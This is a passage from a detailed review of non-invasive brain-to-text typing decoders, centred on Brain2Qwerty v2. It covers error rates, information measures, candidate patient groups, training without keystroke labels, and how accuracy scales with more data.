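Five-word sentences would explain only the first column, eight-word sentences would explain only the second, and no length in between fits both. Only 19% of this person's sentences had exactly one wrong word, whereas independent errors would give 31% to 41%. Even if the true share with at most one error was half, as Zhang and colleagues put it, sentences with exactly one error would still be too rare for errors to be independent. So errors probably cluster. Clustering would be expected from a system whose language model tends either to repair a sentence or to replace it with a different one, though large differences in sentence length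 or difficulty could produce some of the same effect.

Clustering helps the user because the same number of wrong words leaves more messages free of errors. It also means that 3% is too low for the average v2 participant. The best participant's 28% would bring the nine-person average to 3.1% even if nobody else had produced a perfect sentence.

We can use these shares to compare the decoder with slower but more accurate aids. Suppose a paralysed person attempted to type at 22 words a minute, the best speed in Jude and colleagues' study, and repeated each sentence until it came out right. If 28% of attempts succeeded, the person would communicate about six correct words a minute (22 × 0.28), the same rate as picking a letter by eye every two seconds. If 3% succeeded, the rate would drop to 0.7 words a minute, little better than the P300 speller in the example above. Both figures are optimistic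 because they exclude the time needed to check each attempt. They are also based on every attempt at a sentence having the same chance of success, but a sentence that is hard to decode once will probably be hard to decode again.

### A common measure for different decoders

Systems with similar error rates can also have very different abilities. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* reports a WER of 36.6% from MEG on 100 sentences chosen for their clinical usefulness, slightly lower than v2's 39%. But the participant was listening to speech, and the decoder chose from only 92 words and was given the number of words and when each one began. The 36.6% also required five recordings of every word, and with one recording the WER was 65.6%.

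Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, propose a score that takes vocabulary into account. They call it open-vocabulary mutual information (OVMI). It estimates how much information a decoder conveys for each word that a user might want to say, including words the decoder cannot produce:

$$I_{\text{OVMI}} = C(S)\; I(X;Y \mid X \in S)$$

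$S$ is the decoder's vocabulary, and $C(S)$ is the probability that the intended word $X$ belongs to it. The second factor is the information that the output $Y$ gives about $X$ when $X$ is in $S$. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In their example, a user may want to say any of 1,000 equally likely words. Decoder A covers only 50 of them but never makes a mistake. Picking one word out of 50 conveys log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, but the user wants one of those words only 5% of the time, so A conveys 0.28 bits on average. Decoder B covers all 1,000 words and is right half the time. Identifying a word completely would take 9.97 bits. After B's output, the listener still lacks one bit for whether the word is right and an average of 4.98 bits for which of the other 999 words it should have been.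 B therefore conveys 3.98 bits, 14 times as much as A, despite its lower accuracy.

Some words are much more common than others in real speech, so Jayalath and colleagues take word frequencies from British film and television subtitles and express each score as a percentage of the information in that language. Card and colleagues' implant scores 93.7%, and the large-vocabulary version of Willett and colleagues' implant scores 72.0%. A 2021 implant with a 50-word vocabulary scores 4.7%. Decoders that use MEG recordings of people listening to speech score between 0.3% and 2.4%.

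The result depends heavily on what the user is expected to talk about. The 2021 implant's score rises from 4.7% to 30.7% when measured against a list of 36 core words for communication aids, because its designers chose its vocabulary for patients' needs. The scores of the large-vocabulary implants hardly change. A patient who mainly wants to make basic requests could therefore rank two systems differently from someone who wants to hold a conversation.

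Jayalath and colleagues do not score Brain2Qwerty v2, but their method can give a rough estimate. With a very large vocabulary, the score is slightly below the word accuracy. An accuracy of 76.2% gave a score of 72.0%, and 97.5% gave 93.7%. Qwen3-4B can write almost any English word, so v2's word accuracy of 61% would correspond to a score of about 57%. That is far above the scores of the 50-word implants and the MEG listening studies.

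This estimate makes v2 look better than it is. The score treats each word separately, so a word that the language model predicts from the surrounding words counts as much as one that the encoder decodes from brain activity. The simple version of the formula also assumes that mistakes are spread evenly across the vocabulary, while v2's mistakes tend to be plausible ones. The score does not account for speed. The participants in the v2 study could type, whereas the man who used the 2021 implant was paralysed and could not speak. Jayalath and colleagues themselves call for tests with users before anyone uses a decoder in practice.

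### Whether a weaker aid would be worth having

Patients want speed and accuracy, but they may also care about privacy, independence and avoiding surgery. Nature Asia notes that typing with an implant can be more private than using a system that turns speech into text, and a scanner-based typing aid could share that advantage if its operators did not need to see the text. The complaints about existing devices suggest that ease of use matters too. The people who praise implants have already accepted surgery, so their experience cannot show how many others would refuse it, or how many errors those others would tolerate to avoid it.

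The case for an aid at v2's level is strongest for people who have no good option. A person who has lost dependable control of their eyes, and who refuses surgery or is too ill for it, may be limited to a few yes-or-no answers at a time. For them, even six correct words a minute would be a large improvement, so the aid would not need to match an implant. They could also stop using it at any time without surgery to remove it.

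The case for a brain decoder is weak for people who can use an eye tracker. To match someone who writes six correct words a minute by eye, a decoder running at 22 words a minute has to get 27% of sentences entirely right. If errors are independent and sentences are seven words long, that requires a word error rate (WER) of about 17%, and matching twelve words a minute requires about 8%. Errors tend to cluster in some sentences, which relaxes these targets somewhat, so the best v2 participant just reaches the first target with a WER of 22%, but the average participant is far from both. Eye tracker users can also see and correct each letter, and the device works at the bedside.

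Settling the disagreement therefore requires knowing how many people cannot communicate well enough with their eyes and cannot or will not have an implant, and whether their brains still produce a usable typing signal. Most people with classical locked-in syndrome can already communicate with their eyes, so v2 at its present accuracy would probably add nothing for them. The case for v2 depends on a smaller group with more severe paralysis, in whom nobody has yet tested it and even an implant has had limited success.

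## Choosing which patients to try first

No one has published a test of Brain2Qwerty in patients, so the choice of whom to try first must rest on indirect evidence. Version 2 relies mainly on motor-cortex activity during finger movements. It could help a paralysed person only if trying to move a finger still produced that activity, with a recognisably different pattern for each key. ScienceBlog's *The Brain That Learned to Type Again* notes that typing implants likewise cannot serve people who have no finger-related activity in the motor cortex.

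### Spinal cord injury

A spinal cord injury leaves the motor cortex intact, but commands no longer reach the hand muscles and sensations from the fingers no longer reach the brain. After years of this, the brain might stop representing each finger separately.

Kikkert, Pfyffer and colleagues (2021) looked for this loss with fMRI in *Finger somatotopy is preserved after tetraplegia but deteriorates over time*. They scanned 14 people with tetraplegia, injured between six months and 33 years earlier, and 18 healthy people. Participants moved one finger at a time, or tried to, and the researchers measured how much the brain's response differed between each of the ten pairs of fingers. In healthy people, fingers that often move together produce similar responses, which gives a characteristic pattern across the ten pairs. The patients' patterns were not measurably different from this, and were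 far more typical than those of people born without a hand, who never develop this finger map. One patient with no movement or feeling in the hands still had a recognisable map. However, the maps became less typical as the years passed, and Kikkert and colleagues suggest that the first few years after the injury are the best time to use them.

These maps come from the somatosensory cortex, the strip next to the motor cortex that normally processes touch. In the motor cortex, the study found a normal overall level of activity, which does not show that each finger has its own pattern there. fMRI also combines data from many repeated movements, whereas a typing decoder has to recognise a single attempt lasting a fraction of a second.

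Faster recordings, made with EEG and MEG, are less encouraging. *Altered Sensorimotor Cortical Activities During Forearm Movement in Humans With Spinal Cord Injury* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that decoders recognise intended movements from EEG much less accurately after a spinal cord injury than in healthy people. *Effect of long-term paired associative stimulation on the modulation of cortical sensorimotor oscillations*, a small MEG study, followed five people with long-standing, incomplete injuries through 16 to 22 days of a treatment meant to strengthen the connections between brain and hand. In four of them, the treatment restored the change in brain rhythms that normally accompanies a hand movement. The signal must therefore have been abnormal beforehand, even though these patients could still move the hand to some extent.

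The best evidence that separate finger signals survive comes from Jude and colleagues' implant study, in which one of the two typists had a spinal cord injury. The electrodes were in the motor cortex, though, and a signal that is clear there may be too weak for a scanner to detect.

### What MEG can detect from a paralysed hand

Fukuma, Yanagisawa and colleagues (2016), in *Real-Time Control of a Neuroprosthetic Hand by Magnetoencephalographic Signals from Paralysed Patients*, tested the scanner directly. Eight of the nine participants had a brachial plexus root avulsion, an injury that tears the nerves of one arm out of the spinal cord, and the ninth had lost a hand. Each man tried to grasp with the affected hand 40 times and to open it 40 times, then made the same movements with his healthy hand. The researchers used a classifier to infer from the MEG signals which movement he was attempting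 or making.

| Task | Affected hand | Healthy hand |
|---|---|---|
| Telling grasping from opening (chance 50%) | 68.1% | 71.8% |
| Telling moving from resting | 93.8% | 92.1% |
| Detecting the start of a movement to within half a second | 63.0% | 63.1% |

The two hands gave similar results, which is the strongest sign so far that MEG can detect an attempted movement about as well as a real one. But nine people are too few to establish that the results are equal. The 95% confidence interval for the first row, which we calculated from the study's statistical test, runs from about 18 points worse with the affected hand to 11 points better.

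Five participants then tried to control a prosthetic hand live. It moved about 0.8 seconds after they formed the intention, and made the right movement more often than chance for only two of them.

Time since injury does not seem to explain which patients kept the signal. In eight of the nine men, the sensorimotor cortex opposite the affected hand responded differently to the two movements. The exception was subject 9, who had been injured 21 years earlier (Fukuma, Yanagisawa and colleagues, 2016, *Corrigendum*). Subject 6 still showed the difference 38 years after his injury.

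All nine men had one good hand and no brain injury, so none needed a communication aid. They also had to make only two whole-hand movements, whereas Jude and colleagues' keyboard uses 30 finger movements. The scanner recordings were often not enough to tell grasping from opening, and telling neighbouring keys apart may be much harder, although v2's far larger training set and newer methods would help.

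### Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis

ALS is a harder case because it kills nerve cells in the motor cortex as well as in the brainstem and spinal cord. How much of the loss occurs in each area varies between patients, so two people with equally paralysed hands could have very different amounts of working motor cortex.

Implant studies show that a usable signal can last for years. The man in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* received his electrodes five years after his ALS began. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor control* reports that he later communicated with the implant almost every day. His implant used speech signals, but finger signals can survive too, since the other typist in Jude and colleagues' study also had ALS.

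The brain signals a patient uses to control a device can also fade. *Longevity of a Brain–Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman with advanced ALS who operated a spelling program by trying to move her hand. Electrodes over her motor cortex detected each attempt, which the program treated as a click. She used the system at home for seven years, and relied on it more as she lost the ability to control her eye tracker. From the sixth year she used it less, and eventually it became unreliable. The researchers found no technical fault, but her brain signals had weakened and scans showed that her brain was shrinking, so the disease was probably responsible.

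The loss of cells may also affect MEG more than an implant. An electrode in the cortex can pick up a few surviving cells beside it, whereas MEG can detect a field only when tens of thousands of cells are active together. If ALS destroyed half of the cells that produce the field for a finger movement, the field would be roughly half as strong, while the noise in the scanner would stay the same. To make up for this by averaging, as the P300 speller does, the patient would have to attempt each letter four times. This is a rough estimate, since ALS may also change how the surviving cells behave.

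The most relevant MEG work in ALS is on speech, by Jun Wang's group at the University of Texas at Austin. In *Neural Speech Decoding for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, Dash, Ferrari and colleagues (2020) recorded people with ALS while they imagined saying one of five phrases or said it aloud. The best classifier identified 75% of the imagined phrases and 88% of the spoken ones, compared with 20% expected by chance. Both results were below those of healthy participants. *Decoding kinematic information from beta-band motor rhythms of speech motor cortex* reports accuracies of 80–95% on five-phrase tasks in the group's other studies.

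Choosing among five phrases conveys very little information. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the four wrong phrases, 75% accuracy gives

$$\log_2 5 + 0.75 \log_2 0.75 + 0.25 \log_2 \frac{0.25}{4} \approx 1.0 \text{ bit}$$

per phrase, the same as one reliable answer to a yes-or-no question. Even that may be optimistic, because the researchers tried seven types of classifier on several features of the signal and highlighted the best results. Participants who could say the phrases aloud were also far from locked in. Imagined phrases raise a further problem, since nobody can check what a person imagined, as *Decoding Imagined and Spoken Phrases From Non-invasive Neural (MEG) Signals* points out.

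The group's later work has not brought MEG much closer to patients who cannot speak. In *Automatic detection of ALS from single-trial MEG signals during speech tasks*, Dash, Teplansky and colleagues (2024) looked for differences between people with and without ALS to diagnose the disease. If those differences are large enough for a diagnosis, a decoder trained only on healthy people would start at a disadvantage with ALS patients. In *Optimal sensor set for MEG-based spontaneous and intended speech decoding toward practical communication*, Alba Diaz, Kwon and colleagues (2026) returned to healthy volunteers, seven adults aged 22 to 30 who said "yes" or "no" whenever they chose.

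### Brainstem stroke

Like a spinal cord injury, a stroke in the pons usually spares the motor cortex, but it is much more likely to take away speech.

*Reach and grasp by people with tetraplegia using a neurally controlled robotic arm* (Hochberg, Bacher and colleagues, 2012) showed that signals for hand and arm movement can last for many years after a brainstem stroke. Its two participants, whose strokes had happened roughly 15 and five years earlier, controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in the hand area of the motor cortex. The woman whose stroke was older used the arm to drink coffee from a bottle. Signals for speech survive too. Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* describes an implant study of one person with a brainstem stroke and three with ALS.

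Reaching for a bottle requires a direction and a grip, which is much simpler than moving ten fingers separately. It is still unknown whether MEG could distinguish one attempted keystroke from another in these patients. But the anatomy gives no reason to expect a weaker signal than after a spinal cord injury, and the condition tends to remain stable, so a decoder would not have to adapt as disease destroyed the source of the signal.

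### Cortical stroke and aphasia

A stroke in the cortex can damage the motor area, the language areas or both. If the stroke paralyses one hand but spares language, the person can type with the other hand and does not need a brain decoder. People with aphasia need help most, but a typing decoder is the wrong kind of aid for them.

Brain2Qwerty decodes the finger movements that spell out a sentence, so the person must first find the words, put them in order and spell them. If someone with aphasia wanted to ask for her daughter but the word that came to mind was "son", her motor cortex would prepare the movements for S, O and N, and even a perfect decoder would write "son". More accurate recordings could not correct this mistake, because it happened before the signal being decoded.

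The language model could make matters worse by hiding the patient's errors. Someone with severe aphasia might produce fragments or strings of letters that are not words, and v2's language model would tend to turn them into a normal sentence. Relatives would see fluent text and might believe the patient had written it. With a letter board, they would at least see that the spelling had broken down.

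Many people with aphasia also have a weak or paralysed right hand, because the left half of the brain controls that hand and usually language. Touch typists use the right hand for about 41% of the letters in English text on a QWERTY keyboard. If a stroke had destroyed the part of the motor cortex that controls the right hand, the decoder would have to guess those letters from the rest of the sentence.

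A decoder that recovered meaning without going through spelling might suit some of these patients better. It would be a different system from Brain2Qwerty, and the fMRI work on meaning by Tang and colleagues relied on people who could understand the sentences they heard.

### Complete locked-in syndrome

People with complete locked-in syndrome have the greatest need, because they have no other way to communicate. They are also the hardest to study, because if a decoder fails, researchers cannot ask them whether they were asleep, misunderstood the task or were trying as hard as possible.

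An influential 2017 study, the main evidence that completely locked-in patients could communicate without surgery, has been retracted. In *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State*, Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues asked four people with advanced ALS questions with known answers and told them to think "yes" or "no", while a cap shone near-infrared light through the scalp to measure changes in blood oxygen. The paper reported that a classifier identified the right answer more than 70% of the time. Martin Spüler, a computer scientist at the University of Tübingen, reanalysed the data and found no reliable difference between the "yes" and "no" responses. After an investigation, the German Research Foundation concluded in 2019 that Chaudhary and the senior researcher, Niels Birbaumer, had committed scientific misconduct, and *PLOS Biology* retracted the paper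 that December. Both men stood by their results. The retraction does not prove that such communication is impossible.

Better evidence came from an implant, although Chaudhary and Birbaumer also led this study, so many would want an independent group to repeat it. In *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient enabled via auditory neurofeedback training*, Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022) placed two sets of 64 electrodes in the motor areas of a man in his thirties with ALS. They first asked him to attempt or imagine movements, but found no usable signal for almost three months. They then played him a tone whose pitch rose and fell with the firing of his brain cells, and he learned to control it. A high tone meant "yes" and a low one "no", which let him choose letters as a computer read them out. He wrote about one letter a minute, and his text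 was intelligible on 44 of 107 days. In his messages, he asked for soup and invited his young son to watch a film.

The case shows that at least one person in this condition could communicate deliberately, but it is discouraging for a typing decoder because his attempts to communicate through attempted movement failed. He succeeded by learning to control a signal that he could hear, and Brain2Qwerty provides no such feedback.

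### Who should go first

The patients most likely to produce a usable signal are not the ones who most need the aid. It therefore makes sense to start with people who can show whether the method works, then move on to those who would use it.

The first participants should be people with a recent spinal cord injury who have paralysed hands but can still speak. They could tell the researchers which key they tried to press, when they lost their place and whether the task was exhausting. They would gain little from the device, and the researchers would have to tell them this when asking for consent. If the decoder failed in this group, there would be little reason to put more severely affected people through long recordings.

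People who are locked in after a brainstem stroke should come next, starting with those who can still answer reliably with their eyes. They could use eye movements to give consent and to confirm or reject the decoder's output. If the decoder worked for them, the researchers could offer it to people with the same condition whose eye control is too poor for an eye tracker.

People with ALS should have a separate study that begins while they can still type, so that researchers can track the signal as their hands weaken. If the study waited until the late stages, the signal would be weakest and the checks on the output least reliable. People in a complete locked-in state should join only after the method has worked in people who can confirm their messages. People with aphasia should not take part in trials of a typing decoder unless tests show they can still compose and spell the sentences they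 want to send.

Some practical problems would exclude people from any of these groups:

- **Ventilators.** Their motors and metal parts can disturb the recording. Excluding everyone who uses one would remove many people with high spinal cord injuries or advanced ALS, so early results might not apply to them.
- **Metal in the body.** Foldes, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Case Study*, note that people with paralysis increasingly have implanted hardware that rules out MRI. Pacemakers, drug pumps and the plates that hold a broken neck together could all interfere with MEG too. A test recording of a few minutes would show whether the interference was tolerable.
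- **Involuntary movement.** Spasms shift the head inside the fixed helmet, and active muscles produce magnetic fields of their own. They could also mislead the researchers, because a decoder might learn from a twitch in the arm that only some patients have. Sensors on the arm muscles would help to rule this out.
- **No typing experience.** This is a reason to postpone someone's turn, and it need not exclude them permanently. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex during typing skill acquisition* describes an implant user, T18, who was unfamiliar with touch-typing and improved noticeably over successive sessions. He had 384 recording channels inside his brain, however, and a beginner's less consistent movements might be harder to decode from outside the head.

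A short screening session could spare unsuitable candidates the 10 hours of recording that each v2 participant completed. The researchers might ask for 300 attempted key presses, half with each hand and in random order. At the pace Fukuma and colleagues used, one every 5.5 seconds, this would take less than half an hour. They could then train a simple classifier to tell left from right on 200 of the attempts and test it on the other 100. If a patient had no usable signal, the classifier would get 59 or more right only about 4% of the time, but if it was as accurate as it was for v1's healthy typists (74%), it would almost never score below 59. A score of 59 or more would justify the longer recordings needed to find out whether individual keys can be told apart.

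## Training the decoder on someone who cannot type

A patient who passed this screening would next have to provide the recordings from which the decoder learns individual letters. In v2, the keyboard supplied the correct text, or label, for every recording, but a paralysed person's attempt to type produces no label. Researchers would have to rebuild the task, though they can recover the labels fairly easily. Imagined movement is probably the wrong choice for most patients, although The Next Web concludes that the new task would have to rely on it. It is harder to say whether an attempt to type produces as clear a signal as a real keystroke, and how many hours of attempts one patient would have to provide.

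### Labels without keystrokes

The researchers can choose the text in advance. A computer reads out a sentence, a tone marks the start, and the patient tries to type the whole sentence at their own pace. The attempt ends when the patient looks up or time runs out. The researchers then pair the recording of that attempt with the sentence. The v2 experiment worked much like this, since its volunteers typed sentences they had just heard.

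This method provides no letter times, so v1 could not have used it. The alignment-free training in v2 (CTC) needs only the sentence, and a three-letter word shows how it finds the letters. Suppose a patient attempts to type "yes" and the encoder divides the recording into four steps. After some training, it gives these probabilities:

| Symbol | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
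| Y | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| S | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Blank | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Seven sequences reduce to "yes" once repeats are merged and blanks removed: "yyes", "yees", "yess", "-yes", "y-es", "ye-s" and "yes-". The probability of each is the product of its four entries, so "y-es" has 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.072. The seven probabilities sum to 0.221, and the four sequences with an E at step 3 contribute 0.174 of this, or 79%. The encoder currently gives E a probability of 50% at that step, so training raises it towards 79%. The training data doesn't show when the patient tried to press E. Over thousands of sentences, however, an assignment keeps working only if it links E to a pattern in the recording that recurs whenever the sentence contains an E.

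The patient must have attempted the chosen sentence for the recording's label to be correct. If they lose their place or skip a word, the encoder will be trained on letters they did not attempt. Patients who can answer with their eyes could reject a failed attempt straight after making it. To estimate how much such mistakes matter, researchers could train two decoders on the v2 recordings, including those with typing errors, using what the volunteers typed as labels for one and the sentences they had heard for the other, and compare the results.

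Prompting creates a subtler risk, because the patient still remembers the sentence they heard while attempting to type it, and the decoder might learn from traces of the sound. It would then do well on prompted sentences but fail on ones the patient composed. To check, the researchers could include trials in which the patient hears and remembers a sentence but doesn't attempt to type it. If the decoder still recovers the sentence, it is not relying on the attempt to type.

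CTC also tends to drop letters when the encoder is unsure, because blanks are then a safe prediction, and a faint signal would make this worse. In *Myovox*, which decodes speech from the facial muscles, the blank's probability peaked at about 92%. Penalising blanks cut the word error rate (WER) on 200 sentences from 77.6% to 60.6%, with no change to the encoder. A decoder for patients would probably need a similar correction, tuned for each person.

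Decoders make the most errors on rare letters and words. According to the website i-SCOOP, v1 identified Z, K and W little better than chance because they made up less than 0.1% of its Spanish training data. *The Hidden Limitations of CTC in SOTA Brain-to-Text BCI Systems* reports that words with a probability below 10% in their sentence have three times the error rate of frequent words. For a patient, those words may be the name of a drug or a grandchild. Since the researchers write the training sentences, they can include rare letters and names from the patient's life.

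The main drawback of training without knowing when each letter was typed is the amount of data required. According to the news site The Decoder, the v2 researchers think the method works only because their dataset was so much larger and more varied than v1's. Patients who cannot type can't provide letter times, and they are also the least able to provide extra hours of recordings.

### Why the typing implant needs only 30 sentences

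The closest working example is the typing implant, which Jude and colleagues report can decode accurately with as few as 30 calibration sentences. Each v2 volunteer typed about 2,400 sentences, some 80 times as many, and decoding was still much less accurate.

Most of the difference comes from the signal. Some of the cells beside an implanted electrode fire more for one finger and some for another, so a few attempts at each key are enough to reveal its pattern. MEG blends the activity of far more cells, so the patterns for neighbouring fingers overlap. Averaging reduces noise only by the square root of the number of examples, so a signal ten times weaker relative to the noise takes 100 times as many examples to learn equally well.

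The number of electrodes may matter too. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the faster typist had 384 electrodes in motor areas and the slower one had 128, although their different conditions could also explain the difference in speed.

The implant's designers also replaced ordinary typing with one simple finger movement per key. A magnetic typing aid could do the same, since a patient who cannot touch a keyboard doesn't need to imitate ordinary typing. Larger and more distinct movements might be easier to tell apart with sensors outside the head. But recordings of healthy people typing normally would then be of little use for training the decoder.

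According to Scientific American, users have to recalibrate this implant every time they use it, which Daniel Rubin, one of the researchers, compares to tuning a musical instrument each day. Recalibrating with 30 sentences is a nuisance, but doing it with 2,400 would be impossible, so a magnetic aid must be able to reuse most of its training from earlier days.

### Real, attempted and imagined typing

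In attempted typing, the person tries to press the key, but paralysis blocks some or all of the movement. In imagined typing, the person pictures the movement without trying to make it. A healthy typist's recording contains several things that would be missing from recordings of either.

A decoder can learn from the sensory feedback that pressing a key produces in the skin, joints and muscles. v1's windows were long enough to include this feedback. A decoder can also learn from muscle activity. The forearms are far from the helmet, but a typist may tense the neck or move the head very slightly with each press.

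Because BCBL has released the v1 recordings, any laboratory could estimate how much the feedback contributes by retraining v1 on only the part of each window before the key press. The estimate would be imperfect because, at one keystroke every 0.15 seconds, the moments before one press contain feedback from the previous one.

No published MEG study appears to have compared real, attempted and imagined typing in the same people. The nearest evidence comes from simpler tasks. The discussion of patients covered two of these studies, Fukuma's on paralysed hands and the Texas group's on spoken and imagined phrases in ALS. In a later study from the Texas group, *Neural Decoding of Spontaneous Overt and Intended Speech*, Dash, Ferrari and Wang (2024) recorded seven healthy adults who said "yes" or "no" whenever they liked. Their neural network identified the spoken word 90.4% of the time, but the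 intended word only 67.2%.

Accuracy can be misleading when tasks have different numbers of options, so the table also gives each result in bits, assuming errors are spread evenly.

| Task | Real movement | Without movement | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping or opening a hand, real with the healthy hand and attempted with the affected one | 71.8% (0.14 bits) | 68.1% (0.10 bits) | 32% |
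| Five phrases, spoken or imagined, people with ALS | 88% (1.55 bits) | 75% (1.01 bits) | 35% |
| "Yes" or "no", spoken or intended, Dash and colleagues | 90.4% (0.54 bits) | 67.2% (0.09 bits) | 84% |

The volunteers in the last row went on to speak, so the "intended" word was one stage of a normal utterance, and nothing prevented the movement. The row therefore suggests how little of the signal is available without movement and the sound of one's own voice, but it does not measure what a paralysed person's attempt would yield. Only the first row involves attempts by people who could not move normally, and the loss there was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

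Patients should be asked to try to press the keys. Lévy and colleagues suggested imagined typing for people who are locked in, but a person paralysed by a brainstem stroke can usually still try to type. An attempt is also easier to verify, because some patients can still move slightly, and sensors on the forearm could pick up a twitch that shows they were following the sentence. Imagining a movement produces no such twitch, and *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the tiring tasks that make existing non-invasive interfaces hard to use for long.

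### An experiment to bridge the gap

Studying people with one paralysed arm, like most of Fukuma's participants, could settle much of this. In the scanner, someone who could touch-type before the injury would type normally on a real keyboard with the good hand and attempt the remaining letters with the paralysed one. If the right arm was paralysed, for example, the keyboard would record the E and S of "yes" but not the attempted Y. The times of the real keystrokes would narrow down when each attempt took place.

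The researchers would then compare the character error rate (CER) for the two hands within the same sentences, with the language model switched off because it could fill in missing letters from context and hide the difference. The right hand types about 41% of English letters, so 180 test sentences of 27 letters would give roughly 2,000 attempted letters. At an error rate of 30%, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, or rather more if errors cluster. Recruiting some people injured on the left side and others on the right would keep ordinary differences between the hands from distorting the result.

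A second group, made up of healthy volunteers, would help explain the result. Doctors can numb and paralyse a volunteer's arm for a few hours by injecting local anaesthetic around the nerves. Each volunteer could type with both hands before the injection, try to type with the blocked hand after it, and only imagine typing some sentences. A drop in accuracy after the injection would show the effect of losing movement and feedback, separately from any changes that years of paralysis make to the brain.

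If the good hand had a CER of 30% and the paralysed hand 35%, the healthy typists' results would be a fair guide to what patients could achieve. If the paralysed hand's CER were 70% instead, most of what v2 learned from healthy people would depend on actual finger movement, and further work on typing from MEG would be hard to justify. Tests on the volunteers given the anaesthetic could also show whether a decoder trained on a person's real typing still works when that person can only attempt to type. If it does, recordings from healthy typists could reduce the hours of recording patients have to provide.

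### What more data buys

Meta suggests that the gap with implants could narrow further "through data scaling alone", while Zhang and colleagues write, slightly more cautiously, that scaling could partly bridge it. Both refer to the finding that accuracy improves log-linearly with the amount of data, so each doubling brings about the same gain.

*Text Without Typing* gives two points on the curve. With 20 hours of recordings, the encoder's CER was about 50%, and with 90 hours it was about 25%. Going from 20 to 90 hours takes log₂(90/20), or 2.17 doublings, so each doubling lowered the CER by about 25/2.17, or 11.5 percentage points. As a formula, with $h$ for hours:

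$$\text{CER}(h) \approx 50 - 11.5 \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{h}{20}\right)$$

Both points are rounded. The Decoder gives the encoder's final CER as 28%, which would make the gain about 10 points per doubling.

The line cannot continue for long. The CER falls by 25 points whenever the data increase 4.5 times, so it would reach zero at 405 hours and become negative after that. The true curve must flatten before then. One possibility is that the CER halves with each 4.5-fold increase, instead of losing a fixed 25 points. That curve passes through the same two measurements:

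| Total hours | Straight line | Halving curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 45 | 37% | 34% |
| 90 | 25% | 25% |
| 180 | 13% | 18% |
| 405 | 0% | 13% |
| 1,000 | impossible | 8% |

Within the range Meta has measured, the two curves are never much more than two points apart, and noise could easily hide the difference. But at 405 hours they are 13 points apart. i-SCOOP reports a correlation of −0.93 between data and error rate for v1, but this does not help to choose between the curves, because a gently bending curve would also give a strong correlation.

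A third possibility is that the CER will level off well above zero. This would happen if the fields of two neighbouring fingers overlap so much that the sensors cannot separate them, in which case more recordings would not help. Brain2Qwerty v2 found no plateau by 90 hours, but one could begin at 150. After another 90 hours, the straight line and the halving curve would differ by about five points, so doubling the recordings should help show which forecast is closer.

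### Hours from other people

The 90 hours came from nine people. A patient needs to know how many hours they alone would have to contribute, which the curve does not show. Twenty hours on the curve could mean about two hours from each of nine people or ten hours from each of two, and these would have very different implications for a newcomer.

Pooling participants' recordings helps. *Text Without Typing* reports a WER of 66.5% for the median participant when the decoder trained only on that person's recordings, and 47.8% when it trained on everyone's. This improvement of almost 19 points is larger than the one from Meta's language model, and it required no extra work from the participant. But in both cases the participant had already supplied ten hours of recordings, so the comparison shows that other people's recordings are useful in addition to one's own, but not that they can replace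 them.

Meta could use its existing data to measure how v2's accuracy depends on the amount of data from a new user. It would train v2 on eight participants, then add ten minutes, one hour, three hours and finally all ten hours of data from the ninth, and repeat this with each participant in turn as the new user. For anyone planning a trial, the resulting curve of accuracy against personal hours is the most useful information missing from the v2 results. The curve would only describe healthy new users, though, and a patient's signal may differ more from those of the eight training participants than another healthy person's does.

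The best evidence on learning from little personal data comes from people listening to speech. *MEG-XL* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) first trained a network on about 300 hours of MEG recordings from hundreds of people who were resting, moving or listening. This stage, called pre-training, needed no labels because the network learned to fill in hidden three-second blocks, which made up 40% of each recording, from the rest. *MEG-XL* then trained the network on labelled recordings of people listening to stories, to recognise which of 50 common words a person had just heard.

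In the headline comparison, MEG-XL needed one hour of labelled recordings to match an ordinary decoder trained on 50 hours. The saving depends heavily on the dataset. MEG-XL did better throughout on a dataset of 27 people who had each listened for two hours. On a dataset of one person who had listened for 52 hours, the two methods performed equally well up to about 2.5 hours of training data, after which the ordinary decoder did better. Pre-training therefore helps most when each person has given little data, as a patient would.

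With 13% of the training data, MEG-XL scored 47% to 57% on the three datasets. A word counts as correct if it is among the decoder's ten best guesses out of 50 possible words, so chance is 20%. A typing aid at that level would be useless, and Jayalath and Parker Jones say clinical use is distant.

*LibriBrain100* (Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues, 2026) tested a more extreme imbalance. One volunteer listened to audiobooks, podcasts and single sentences for about 80 hours, and 32 others listened for about 40 minutes each. Adding the first volunteer's recordings to the training data improved MEG-XL's score for the others by about 15 points, and all 32 benefited. The researchers then cut each person's own training data to 20 minutes for ten of the 32 and to ten minutes for another ten, and found no significant loss. Since these were different people, some loss may have gone unnoticed. *The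 2026 PNPL Competition* uses the same recordings for a harder test, in which competitors get no training data from the eight new listeners.

Ten minutes of calibration would make a magnetic typing aid much more promising, but there are two reasons for doubt. The first is a flaw that the MEG-XL researchers found in the method they had built on. As with the suspected flaw in v1, overlapping windows of recording can reveal timing. Here they reveal how long each word lasted, which can help a decoder guess short words such as "the" without using brain activity. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* reports that a decoder that processed whole sentences identified 22.3% of words from real MEG and 22.0% from artificial signals that contained no brain activity. When it had to treat each word separately, it identified only 9.5% from real MEG.

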